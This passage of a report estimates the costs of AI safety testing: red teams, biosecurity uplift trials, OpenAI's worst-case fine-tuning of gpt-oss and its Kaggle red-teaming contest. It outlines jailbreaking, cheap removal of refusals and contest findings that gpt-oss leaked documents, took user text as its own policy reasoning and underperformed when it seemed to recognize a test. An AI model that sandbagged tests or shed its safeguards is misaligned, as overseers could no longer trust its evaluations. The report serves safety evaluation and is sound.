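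Safeguards also cost money after testing ends. OpenAI now monitors Astra for unauthorized behavior whenever outside users have it use tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) refers to the "significant compute cost" of this monitoring. The expense grows with the number of users. Publishers of open-weight models don't have this expense because they can't see what users do.

### Permanent teams

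The firmest published headcount is for Microsoft, where more than 70 "internal security and safety experts" tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, according to OpenAI. They came from several disciplines, so Microsoft's permanent red team may be smaller than 70, with colleagues joining for a large project. At the $79 to $160 an hour implied by OpenAI's biosafety salary, a full week's work from 70 people would cost $221,000 to $448,000. Three full weeks would cost $664,000 to $1.34 million, more than the estimated pay for all 5,000 hours of outside testing.

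This report has no similarly firm figures for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), so the table can only illustrate what their teams cost. It uses the same biosafety salary, before equity and benefits. The last column spreads the cost over seven releases a year, roughly OpenAI's pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6.

| Permanent staff | Cost per year | Cost per release |
| --- | --- | --- |
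| 5 | $792,000 to $1.6 million | $113,000 to $229,000 |
| 10 | $1.6 million to $3.2 million | $226,000 to $457,000 |
| 30 | $4.8 million to $9.6 million | $679,000 to $1.4 million |
| 70 | $11.1 million to $22.4 million | $1.6 million to $3.2 million |

OpenAI runs a rapid-response program for new jailbreaks around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees at minimum, since a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 2,000 of them. OpenAI may instead rely on engineers who are on call while doing other jobs, which would cost less. A small open-model developer can do without such a program because it has no hosted model to repair.

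The salary cost of each release depends as much on how often a developer releases models as on the size of its team. Ten specialists cost at most $457,000 per release at a laboratory with seven releases a year, but would cost up to $3.2 million at a startup with one. Even two specialists would cost that startup $317,000 to $640,000, about as much as GPT-5's outside testers cost.

### Networks of outside testers

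OpenAI recruits individual outside testers, such as the 19 biologists, for particular campaigns, and it works with specialist organizations such as FAR.AI. It has also used an online platform run by the security company Gray Swan, where testers made 28,367 attempts to get prohibited biological information out of GPT-5. Those attempts led to 277 high-quality reports, a success rate of just under 1 percent.

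The system card doesn't list pay rates for any of these groups, so the best guides to pay are still recent advertisements and what GPT-4's experts told Murgia.

OpenAI and its testers both benefit from working together repeatedly. The company says its private red-teaming partners have learned its policies and the details of its safeguards over many launches, so they don't start from scratch with each model and they keep the techniques that worked before. Half of the 19 biologists had substantial experience testing earlier OpenAI models, and the company chose the other half for their background in computational biology. All 19 shared discoveries in a group chat.

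Rehiring experienced testers may save OpenAI money on training. If a newcomer needs five hours to learn the interface, the rules and how the model tends to behave, that is 40 percent of the average GPT-5 tester's 12.5 hours. Training 400 newcomers would take 2,000 hours and cost $180,000 at the median rate. If half the testers were returning, OpenAI would save $90,000.

Experienced testers may keep looking where they found flaws before. Newcomers and people from other fields can compensate for this. While preparing for models more dangerous than Astra, OpenAI invited 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to a two-day workshop on which threats to expect and how to test for them. Sixteen hours each would come to 400 hours, or $20,000 to $44,000 at the rates for biology PhDs, plus travel.

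A small developer has no network of testers of its own, and when it tests its first model, no tester has worked with its systems before. It can still hire an organization whose staff have experience testing other companies' models. An engagement the size of FAR.AI's, two people for one week, would cost $8,000 to $24,000 if the organization charged twice what it pays its testers.

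## Biosecurity uplift studies: what they cost and who runs them

Nineteen biologists tested GPT-5's safeguards by spending about 380 hours trying to get prohibited answers out of the model. An uplift study measures whether such answers would help someone make a biological weapon, and it requires more participants, more time and sometimes a laboratory. The largest public uplift study scheduled almost 24,000 participant-hours and cost $1.9 million.

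### Anthropic's 150 hours with biosecurity experts

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early six-month project, with no comparison group, in which the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts. They defined what information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be, learned to get around the model's refusals, and judged its answers. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic worried that, without countermeasures, such models could pose a real risk within two to three years.

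Recruiters offer biologists with doctorates $50 to $110 an hour in 2026, so 150 hours would cost $7,500 to $16,500. Anthropic wanted people with decades of experience, who probably charge more, but even at $500 an hour the total would be $75,000.

The experts averaged about six hours a week, so their hours don't explain why the project lasted six months. Anthropic's staff also had to build a secure interface to a version of the model without the usual monitoring, and turn what the experts knew into automated tests. One employee on the salary OpenAI offered its biosafety specialist would cost $79,200 to $160,000 over six months, at least as much as the experts would at $500 an hour.

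Finding the experts was harder than paying them. Anthropic wrote that this work requires trusted third parties and strong information security because the tests are likely to contain sensitive information. It left the details of its findings out of its public account and briefed governments and other laboratories privately. This secrecy is reasonable, but developers who weren't briefed can't reuse the work and would have to find their own trusted experts.

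Anthropic finished with more experiments to run than it had at the start. It considered one of them very important, an uplift study to measure how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine.

### Planning an attack on paper

OpenAI published a study of this kind six months later. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. All the participants answered questions about the steps of creating a biological threat. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

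The title of a commentary on the study, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, overstates the result. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, OpenAI could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Accounts of an even smaller study differ on whether the model helped. The research organization RAND and the contractor Gryphon Scientific had several teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. In a statement to the US Senate, Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande reported that teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but that there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. According to the commentary on OpenAI's study, RAND's published report showed no effect.

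Participants in desk studies cost fairly little to hire. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)* sought science and engineering graduates without biology degrees for a study by an unnamed AI laboratory. They were to work 16 hours over two days, for $640 each. OpenAI didn't say what it paid participants in its 2024 study. If none of them worked longer than 16 hours, and it paid the students $40 an hour and the biologists at most $110, their pay totaled no more than $120,000. That excludes pay for the people who designed the tasks and graded the answers.

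### The Active Site trial

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Biologists disagreed about how much laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", skill that people gain through practice and can't easily get from a text. Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested this in the summer of 2025 with people who had almost no laboratory experience.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, in a biosafety level 2 laboratory (the second of four levels of containment) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Those with models could choose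 among the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block responses about dangerous biology.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could make anything dangerous. It gave participants goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but no instruction in biology.

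Three of the tasks formed the core workflow, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is the source of the percentages for individual tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
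| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with models and five without. On that measure, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

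Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. People with AI models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

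The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates it observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6 percent to about 12.4 percent of participants. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require about 440 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Paying 880 people at the rates estimated below would cost $2.7 million to $4.4 million before laboratory expenses.

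The result was still informative, because many experts had expected a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out. Their median prediction was that 12 percent of participants would succeed without models and 27 percent with them. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

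### What $1.9 million paid for

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes in an essay for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's "dedicated focus for over a year". He doesn't say whether the $1.9 million includes their salaries.

Participants' pay can be estimated from a recruitment notice. Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist* (2025) offered $20 to $22 an hour, or $5,000 in total for twelve weeks starting on June 2, including a $1,000 bonus for completing the study. The trial began more than three weeks after that date. If Active Site paid all 153 participants $20 an hour for only the 156 scheduled hours, it would have paid $477,000. If everyone received the full $5,000, it would have paid $765,000. Participants' pay was therefore probably between 25 and 40 percent of the published cost.

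Assuming four people at a Boston-area nonprofit each earned $150,000 for one year, their salaries would total $600,000. If the $1.9 million included them, $535,000 to $823,000 would remain for the laboratory, materials, recruitment and everything else. That is plausible for eight weeks of work by 153 people, so the published figure may well include salaries. Companies contributed to recruitment, space and equipment, but Hong and colleagues don't say whether the companies charged for this. The next table shows how much the uncertainty about salaries matters.

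| Measure | Salaries included ($1.9 million) | Salaries extra ($2.5 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per participant (153) | $12,400 | $16,300 |
| Per participant who attended at least 35 sessions (128) | $14,800 | $19,500 |
| Per scheduled participant-hour (23,868) | $80 | $105 |

An hour of a novice's time in this trial cost about as much as an hour of a biologist's in ordinary red-teaming, although the novice received only about a quarter of that amount. The trial's 23,868 hours were almost five times the 5,000 that outside experts spent on GPT-5.

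The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies set up, funded the trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the design and operations. A nonprofit ran the trial but depended on the frontier companies for part of the funding and for versions of their models without classifiers.

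### Benchmarks and how long they last

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on practical problems in virology laboratories, cost $0.4 million to build. LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions from FutureHouse, cost $2.9 million. By his figures, the trial cost nearly five times as much as the virology test and a third less than LAB-Bench.

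Almost all of a benchmark's cost is fixed, so the cost per model falls as more models are tested. If a benchmark costs $400,000 to build and is used on 20 models, construction costs $20,000 per model. A trial with people, however, has to recruit new participants each time, because those who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices.

That advantage lasts only while a benchmark can help rule out danger. If models score well below experts, a developer can argue that they are unlikely to provide an expert's help. Once models outscore experts, the developer can no longer make that argument, though the test can still be used to check whether a model has reached a known level. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and the trial then showed that such a score doesn't mean novices will succeed in a laboratory.

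Righetti therefore suggests comparing annual costs. A $400,000 benchmark that remains useful for two years costs $200,000 a year. If models beat each version within six months and its builders have to write a harder one, the cost is $800,000 a year. Replacing a benchmark as expensive as LAB-Bench every six months would cost $5.8 million a year, compared with $3.8 million for two trials the size of Active Site's.

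Trials go out of date too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks of Active Site's participants. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which required no laboratory skill. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, and in their last attempt 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones and four more used the wrong method.

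Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41 percent. Bad advice may therefore have caused much of the failure that looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. But the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7 percent of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, and 11 percent in 2030.

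### Smaller designs

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, tried a much cheaper version. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task, getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, took about three days. Five participants used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet.

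On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four with the model and three without. The researchers confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without. A difference of one person is too small to show whether the model helped. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which makes both groups look more capable than they were.

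The Los Alamos pilot has no published cost. If its ten employees worked eight-hour days for three to six days, they spent 240 to 480 hours, worth $12,000 to $24,000 at $50 an hour. The pilot was cheap partly because Los Alamos already had the laboratory, the staff and a board to review research on human subjects. OpenAI provided access to its models.

The pilot was more useful for what its organizers observed. An earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on how AI changes people's work, because the studies will usually be too small for statistical tests. That is sensible advice for a pilot, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the size of the effect, which a study of ten people can't measure.

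A computer-based study can involve more people for less money. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk. They gave 57 novices difficult questions from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten novices without science backgrounds worked through many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each.

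Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to over 17 percent with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio; the accuracy rate was about three and a half times as high. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks both groups took. The models often scored higher on their own, so the novices were not using them to full effect. Nearly 90 percent of those with models reported no difficulty with the safeguards.

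The participants were hourly-paid staff and volunteers, and the total cost is unpublished. If the ten people worked full time for eight weeks and each of the other 47 worked 13 hours, they spent 3,811 hours, which would cost $152,000 at the $40 an hour that Mercor offered, or 8 percent of the Active Site trial's cost. The cost is low partly because other people had already paid to build most of the benchmarks. Some of these savings weakened the study, because a few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and another public benchmark online, together with the full text.

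Zhang and colleagues measured whether people at computers could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people in a laboratory could make an experiment work. The error that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the DNA task suggests that the two kinds of study could be connected by identifying the steps where advice decides the outcome and testing new models on those steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose the same approach, in which a consortium would run a few large trials and use the results to design tests that anyone could repeat cheaply.

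### Is talent scarcer than money?

Righetti argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, particularly people good at operations. The Active Site trial did take a lot of organizing. Before the first session, the team designed and tried out the tasks, got ethical approval and recruited the participants. During the trial, two coordinators carried samples from the participants to the scientists so that the scientists wouldn't know who had used AI. A separate committee decided who had attended enough sessions to count, and a ten-member advisory board considered whether publishing the results would be safe. Ten of the paper's twelve authors worked at Active Site, so more people contributed than the four Righetti mentions.

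For frontier laboratories, money can't be the main obstacle. Renting the computers for OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost $1.05 million to $1.96 million, about as much as the whole trial. Even if Active Site had paid each of its four team members $320,000, the top of OpenAI's range for a biosafety specialist, their salaries would have totaled $1.28 million.

Righetti's argument is weaker for organizations with less money. He compares the trial's cost with that of benchmarks, which shows that the trial is reasonable value for those who fund such work, but not that most developers could afford it. Many small developers would find $1.9 million prohibitive even if an experienced team were available. Righetti also has an interest, since his essay advertises jobs at Active Site.

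Money would matter more in a trial with experts. Righetti considers such trials essential for studying unlikely kinds of misuse with very serious consequences, and MATS's *Active Site* lists expert uplift among the nonprofit's possible next projects. People with basic laboratory experience are still affordable. *Synthetic Biology Associate*, a notice for a part-time job in Cambridge, offered $30 an hour for assembling genes with advice from AI tools. But pay alone for 150 biologists with doctorates, at $50 to $110 an hour for 156 hours, would cost $1.17 million to $2.57 million. Few of them could leave their jobs for four hours a day over eight weeks, so the organizers would be short of participants as well as staff.

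### Trials twice a year

The Active Site trial took eight weeks, which is longer than most testing windows, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running a trial about twice a year with several companies' models, rather than one for every model, and using the results to check whether the quicker tests companies run before each release can be trusted. AI companies could pool their money to pay for the trials, or government institutes could run them.

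Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or $1.27 million each if split among the three companies whose models Active Site used. A company with seven releases a year would then pay $181,000 per release, less than the lowest estimate for the outside testing of GPT-5.

Righetti adds that most of the costs are fixed, so including another model is straightforward. That is true if participants may choose freely among the models, as they did at Active Site, but the organizers then learn only how much the models help people in combination. To measure one model separately, they would need another group of about 77 people, whose pay would total $240,000 to $385,000, plus materials and bench space. A developer that wants evidence about its own model would therefore save less by joining a pooled trial than the division above suggests.

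The schedule is also ambitious. The first trial took its team more than a year, and Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after the last session. At that pace, each new trial would begin before the results of the previous one were public. Righetti expects later trials to go faster because the methods now exist. So far, Active Site has moved at about half the proposed rate. In *Summer Humanities Fellow* (2026), it sought people for a similar eight-week study starting exactly a year after the first, at $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400.

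Righetti's proposal depends on releases being reversible. If a trial shows that a hosted model gives dangerous help, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and Righetti thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. He says this reasoning fails when a release can't be rolled back, the stakes are too high, or the next trial is too far away. Published weights can't be recalled, so an open-model developer would have to run the trial before release.

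A developer that finished a model just after a trial had begun would wait up to six months for the next one, then two months for the sessions and perhaps another six for the published analysis. Over those 14 months, salaries for a team of five at $150,000 a year each would total $875,000, nearly half the cost of the trial. Preliminary results would shorten the delay, but the model might still be too outdated to attract users by the time they arrived.

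A small developer could instead rely on a trial of someone else's models. If novices gained little from the strongest hosted models with their classifiers switched off, they would probably gain little from a weaker open-weight model released a year later. This inference depends on the quality of the trial, and the Active Site trial couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled people's chances. It also assumes that nobody makes the open model much better at biology after downloading it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that people might do this by fine-tuning openly available models for a particular task, and a trial of hosted models doesn't test for it.

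## gpt-oss: how OpenAI tested a model it could not recall

On August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on many laptops. The hosted filters and account bans that protected GPT-5 would not work on a downloaded copy, so OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it and measured the result before deciding to publish. It also offered $500,000 to outsiders who found flaws, but only after the weights were public.

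### A three-week delay

ActuIA reported that OpenAI postponed the release in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough. On July 12, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". "This one can't be deprecated," wrote Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

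The launch had been due the following week, so the delay lasted about three weeks. Testing probably began well before the delay. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, cites collections of hacking challenges consulted on May 16, eight weeks before Altman's announcement. The paper doesn't list which tests OpenAI added during the delay.

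Employing five people for three weeks at $150,000 a year each costs about $43,000. OpenAI probably lost little revenue, because it was giving the models away.

### Why OpenAI tested retrained versions

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker won't use the model as released. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models retrained to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

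On long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. A retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20 percent.

Removing refusals can be very cheap. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports 1 to 1.83 GPU hours for its harmful fine-tuning attacks, which would cost at most $11 at $6 an hour. A model as large as gpt-oss-120b would probably need more GPU time. Making a model better at a dangerous task also takes suitable training material and people who know how to use it.

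OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU hours, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI has not disclosed what its own tests cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 hours, which would cost $5.8 million to $12.6 million to rent at late-2026 prices. An attacker with $1 million could therefore rent 8 to 17 percent of those hours.

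### What the retrained versions could do

For biology, OpenAI trained the model further on biological problems and on using a web browser. It compared the result with human experts, three Chinese open-weight models and a version of its o3 model that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was presumably below that level too.

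| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answer | Below | One point above |
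| Long answers about creating threats | About 20% | Above | Below |

SecureBio's tests were less reassuring. Averaged across four of them, retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. They had not retrained the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which strengthens the conclusion. They also warned against relying on such comparisons alone. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the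 last, a series of releases can eventually reach a dangerous level.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and then tested it on professional-level challenges. Its score improved slightly, within the margin of error, and was three percentage points below o3's. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge, and extra training on hacking challenges did little to fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set.

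These results are a poor guide to stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity thirteen months later. An open-weight developer whose model approached that level could not treat gpt-oss's failures as evidence that its own model was safe.

OpenAI may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because its training sets were small, its tools were basic, and it did not try putting back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

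### The outside review

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a retrained version of another model, o4-mini. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added an uncontaminated test of protocol errors and gave the model more training on such errors.

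METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days, and had not asked whether releasing the weights was wise. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so the judgment that a model was below High depended heavily on it.

METR also asked for clear criteria for reaching High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but can't check how OpenAI drew its conclusion from them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to the paper's earlier draft from its public account.

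The review would have been inexpensive. Three reviewers working 40 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $18,000. The review was useful mainly because the reviewers had tested other frontier models or studied AI hacking.

### What OpenAI probably spent

The paper has five authors and thanks eight others for specific help with training, test design, evaluation and coordination. If the five worked full time from May 16 until the release and earned the salary OpenAI offered its biosafety specialist, they cost OpenAI $176,000 to $356,000. Both the working time and the salary are guesses, and machine-learning researchers at OpenAI may well earn more.

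OpenAI also needed biologists. Nineteen scientists with doctorates set the human baseline for ProtocolQA, and 12 set the one for TroubleshootingBench. Experts also wrote more than 100 protocols for TroubleshootingBench, of which OpenAI kept 52. If each protocol took five hours to write and each scientist spent 15 hours on a baseline, the biologists worked 965 hours. At the rates for biology PhDs, that work is worth $48,000 to $106,000, and much of it is a fixed cost.

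### What a small developer could copy

A small developer could make modified versions of its own model and test them for much less than OpenAI spent. The following estimate assumes two engineers paid $150,000 a year, H100s at $2.75 to $6.00 an hour, and existing tests. The quantities are guesses for a modest effort, not scaled down from OpenAI's spending.

| Work | Assumed quantity | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
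| Making a version that doesn't refuse | 100 H100 hours | $275 to $600 |
| Further training in biology and cybersecurity | 2,000 H100 hours | $5,500 to $12,000 |
| Testing all versions and several rival models | 1,000 H100 hours | $2,750 to $6,000 |
| Biologists to check tests and answers | 100 expert hours | $5,000 to $11,000 |
| Two engineers | 8 weeks | $46,000 |
| Total | | $60,000 to $76,000 |

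Salaries make up most of the cost. If the engineers could reuse their software and needed only two weeks for the next model, testing it would cost $25,000 to $41,000. Simulating the attacker OpenAI had in mind, including using that attacker's whole computing budget, would cost at least $1 million.

The cheapest step is to compare the model with open-weight models that people can already download. If it is clearly weaker than several of them in biology and cybersecurity, its developer can reasonably argue that publishing it adds little danger. The comparison requires only computing time and public tests, and many small developers could make this argument. It fails for a model with unusual training in a dangerous field, and it doesn't show that the stronger models were safe to release.

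The further training is harder to copy well. OpenAI used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, with staff who knew how to run it. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the company describing gpt-oss as "the result of billions of dollars of research". A small developer can use open-source training software, but if the retrained model scores badly, the developer may not know whether the model lacks the ability or the engineers failed to bring it out. In the second case, an attacker with better engineers might still succeed.

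Several of the tests were private too. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions about practical knowledge in-house and never published them, so no model could have learned the answers from the internet. ProtocolQA and many hacking challenges are public, which makes them free to use but more likely to appear in a model's training data. SecureBio has its own tests, but a developer would have to persuade SecureBio to run them.

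A small developer also could not easily reproduce the comparison with o3. OpenAI had a version of o3 that didn't refuse, and it had already paid to assess how dangerous o3 was, so it could interpret the scores. It also used o3 to prepare some of the training material. A small developer could pay to query a rival's hosted model, but refusals would distort the comparison on the most sensitive questions. Published scores are a partial substitute if the developer can run exactly the same test.

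### The $500,000 contest

OpenAI opened its public red-teaming contest on the day it released the weights and ran it until August 26 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. A copy of the rules, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), lists ten prizes of $50,000 and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Each team could submit up to five flaws in gpt-oss-20b, such as deception, sabotage, data leaks or deliberate underperformance in tests.

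More than 5,900 people took part in the contest and submitted over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). At $90 an hour, the $500,000 in prize money would have paid for 5,556 expert hours, slightly more than outside testers spent on GPT-5. The contest probably attracted far more work than that. If 600 teams each spent 40 hours, they worked 24,000 hours for an average of $21 an hour, and most of them earned nothing.

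However, OpenAI could not choose what the participants worked on, and judges had to read the entries. At two hours each, judging 600 entries would take 1,200 hours, worth $108,000 at the same rate. Some of the judges came from other organizations and, according to one participant, volunteered their time.

That participant, ndurner, describes several of the findings in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. One team showed that the model could treat text supplied by a user as its own reasoning about OpenAI's policies, and that o4-mini had the same weakness. Ndurner found that gpt-oss could leak documents it had been given to consult, and that it sometimes underperformed when it appeared to recognize a test. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and won one of the prizes, argued that developers need to test whole agents built on a model as well as the model itself.

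OpenAI could use the discovery to protect o4-mini on its own servers, but not the copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded. A business that offers gpt-oss to customers can add a filter against a new attack, but someone who wants to misuse a private copy has no reason to add one. In October 2025 OpenAI published separate models that label content according to a written policy (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025), but these also protect only those who choose to install them.

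Before release, OpenAI had worried that people would retrain the model for malicious use, but the contest's rules excluded retraining it or altering its weights. The contest also covered only the smaller model. For both reasons, it could not check the finding that a maliciously retrained gpt-oss-120b stayed below High.

Small developers may benefit more from the contest than gpt-oss did. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the confirmed findings. Other developers could run those tests on their own models before release for little more than the cost of computing.

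OpenAI could have held the contest on a hosted copy of the model and fixed the flaws participants found before publishing the weights. Participants would have lost the chance to inspect the weights, which the rules allowed and some attacks require. Entries and judging took 37 days, from August 5 to September 11. Waiting that long would cost a five-person developer about $76,000 in salaries, plus the cost of hosting and any repairs.

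## BLOOM and Pythia: the budgets of volunteer collectives

Engineers' salaries make up more than half of the $60,000 to $76,000 that a small developer might spend on a modest version of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests. A volunteer collective doesn't pay those salaries and often borrows its GPUs, so in principle it could test a model for little more than a few specialists' fees. Two such groups, BigScience and EleutherAI, have published enough about their models to show what resources they had and which tests they ran.

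### How BigScience made BLOOM

BigScience was a research collaboration that set out to build a large language model in the open and publish its weights. It grew out of talks in early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and managers at GENCI and IDRIS, the French public bodies that own and run the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. By BigScience's account, the founders applied for five million hours of computing in February 2021, before opening the project to the rest of the world.

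BigScience ran as a year-long workshop. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered and that hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. Hugging Face coordinated their 30 working groups, according to GENCI (2022). In July 2022 the project released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

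BigScience (2022) wrote in BLOOM's model card that all the collaborators were "either volunteers or have an agreement with their employer". The card lists the French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organizations as funders, so companies or universities may have paid for much of the "volunteer" work. I can only guess at the value of that time. If 300 people gave 100 hours each, they worked 30,000 hours, six times as many as outside experts spent on GPT-5. At $50 an hour, that would be $1.5 million.

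### What the computing was worth

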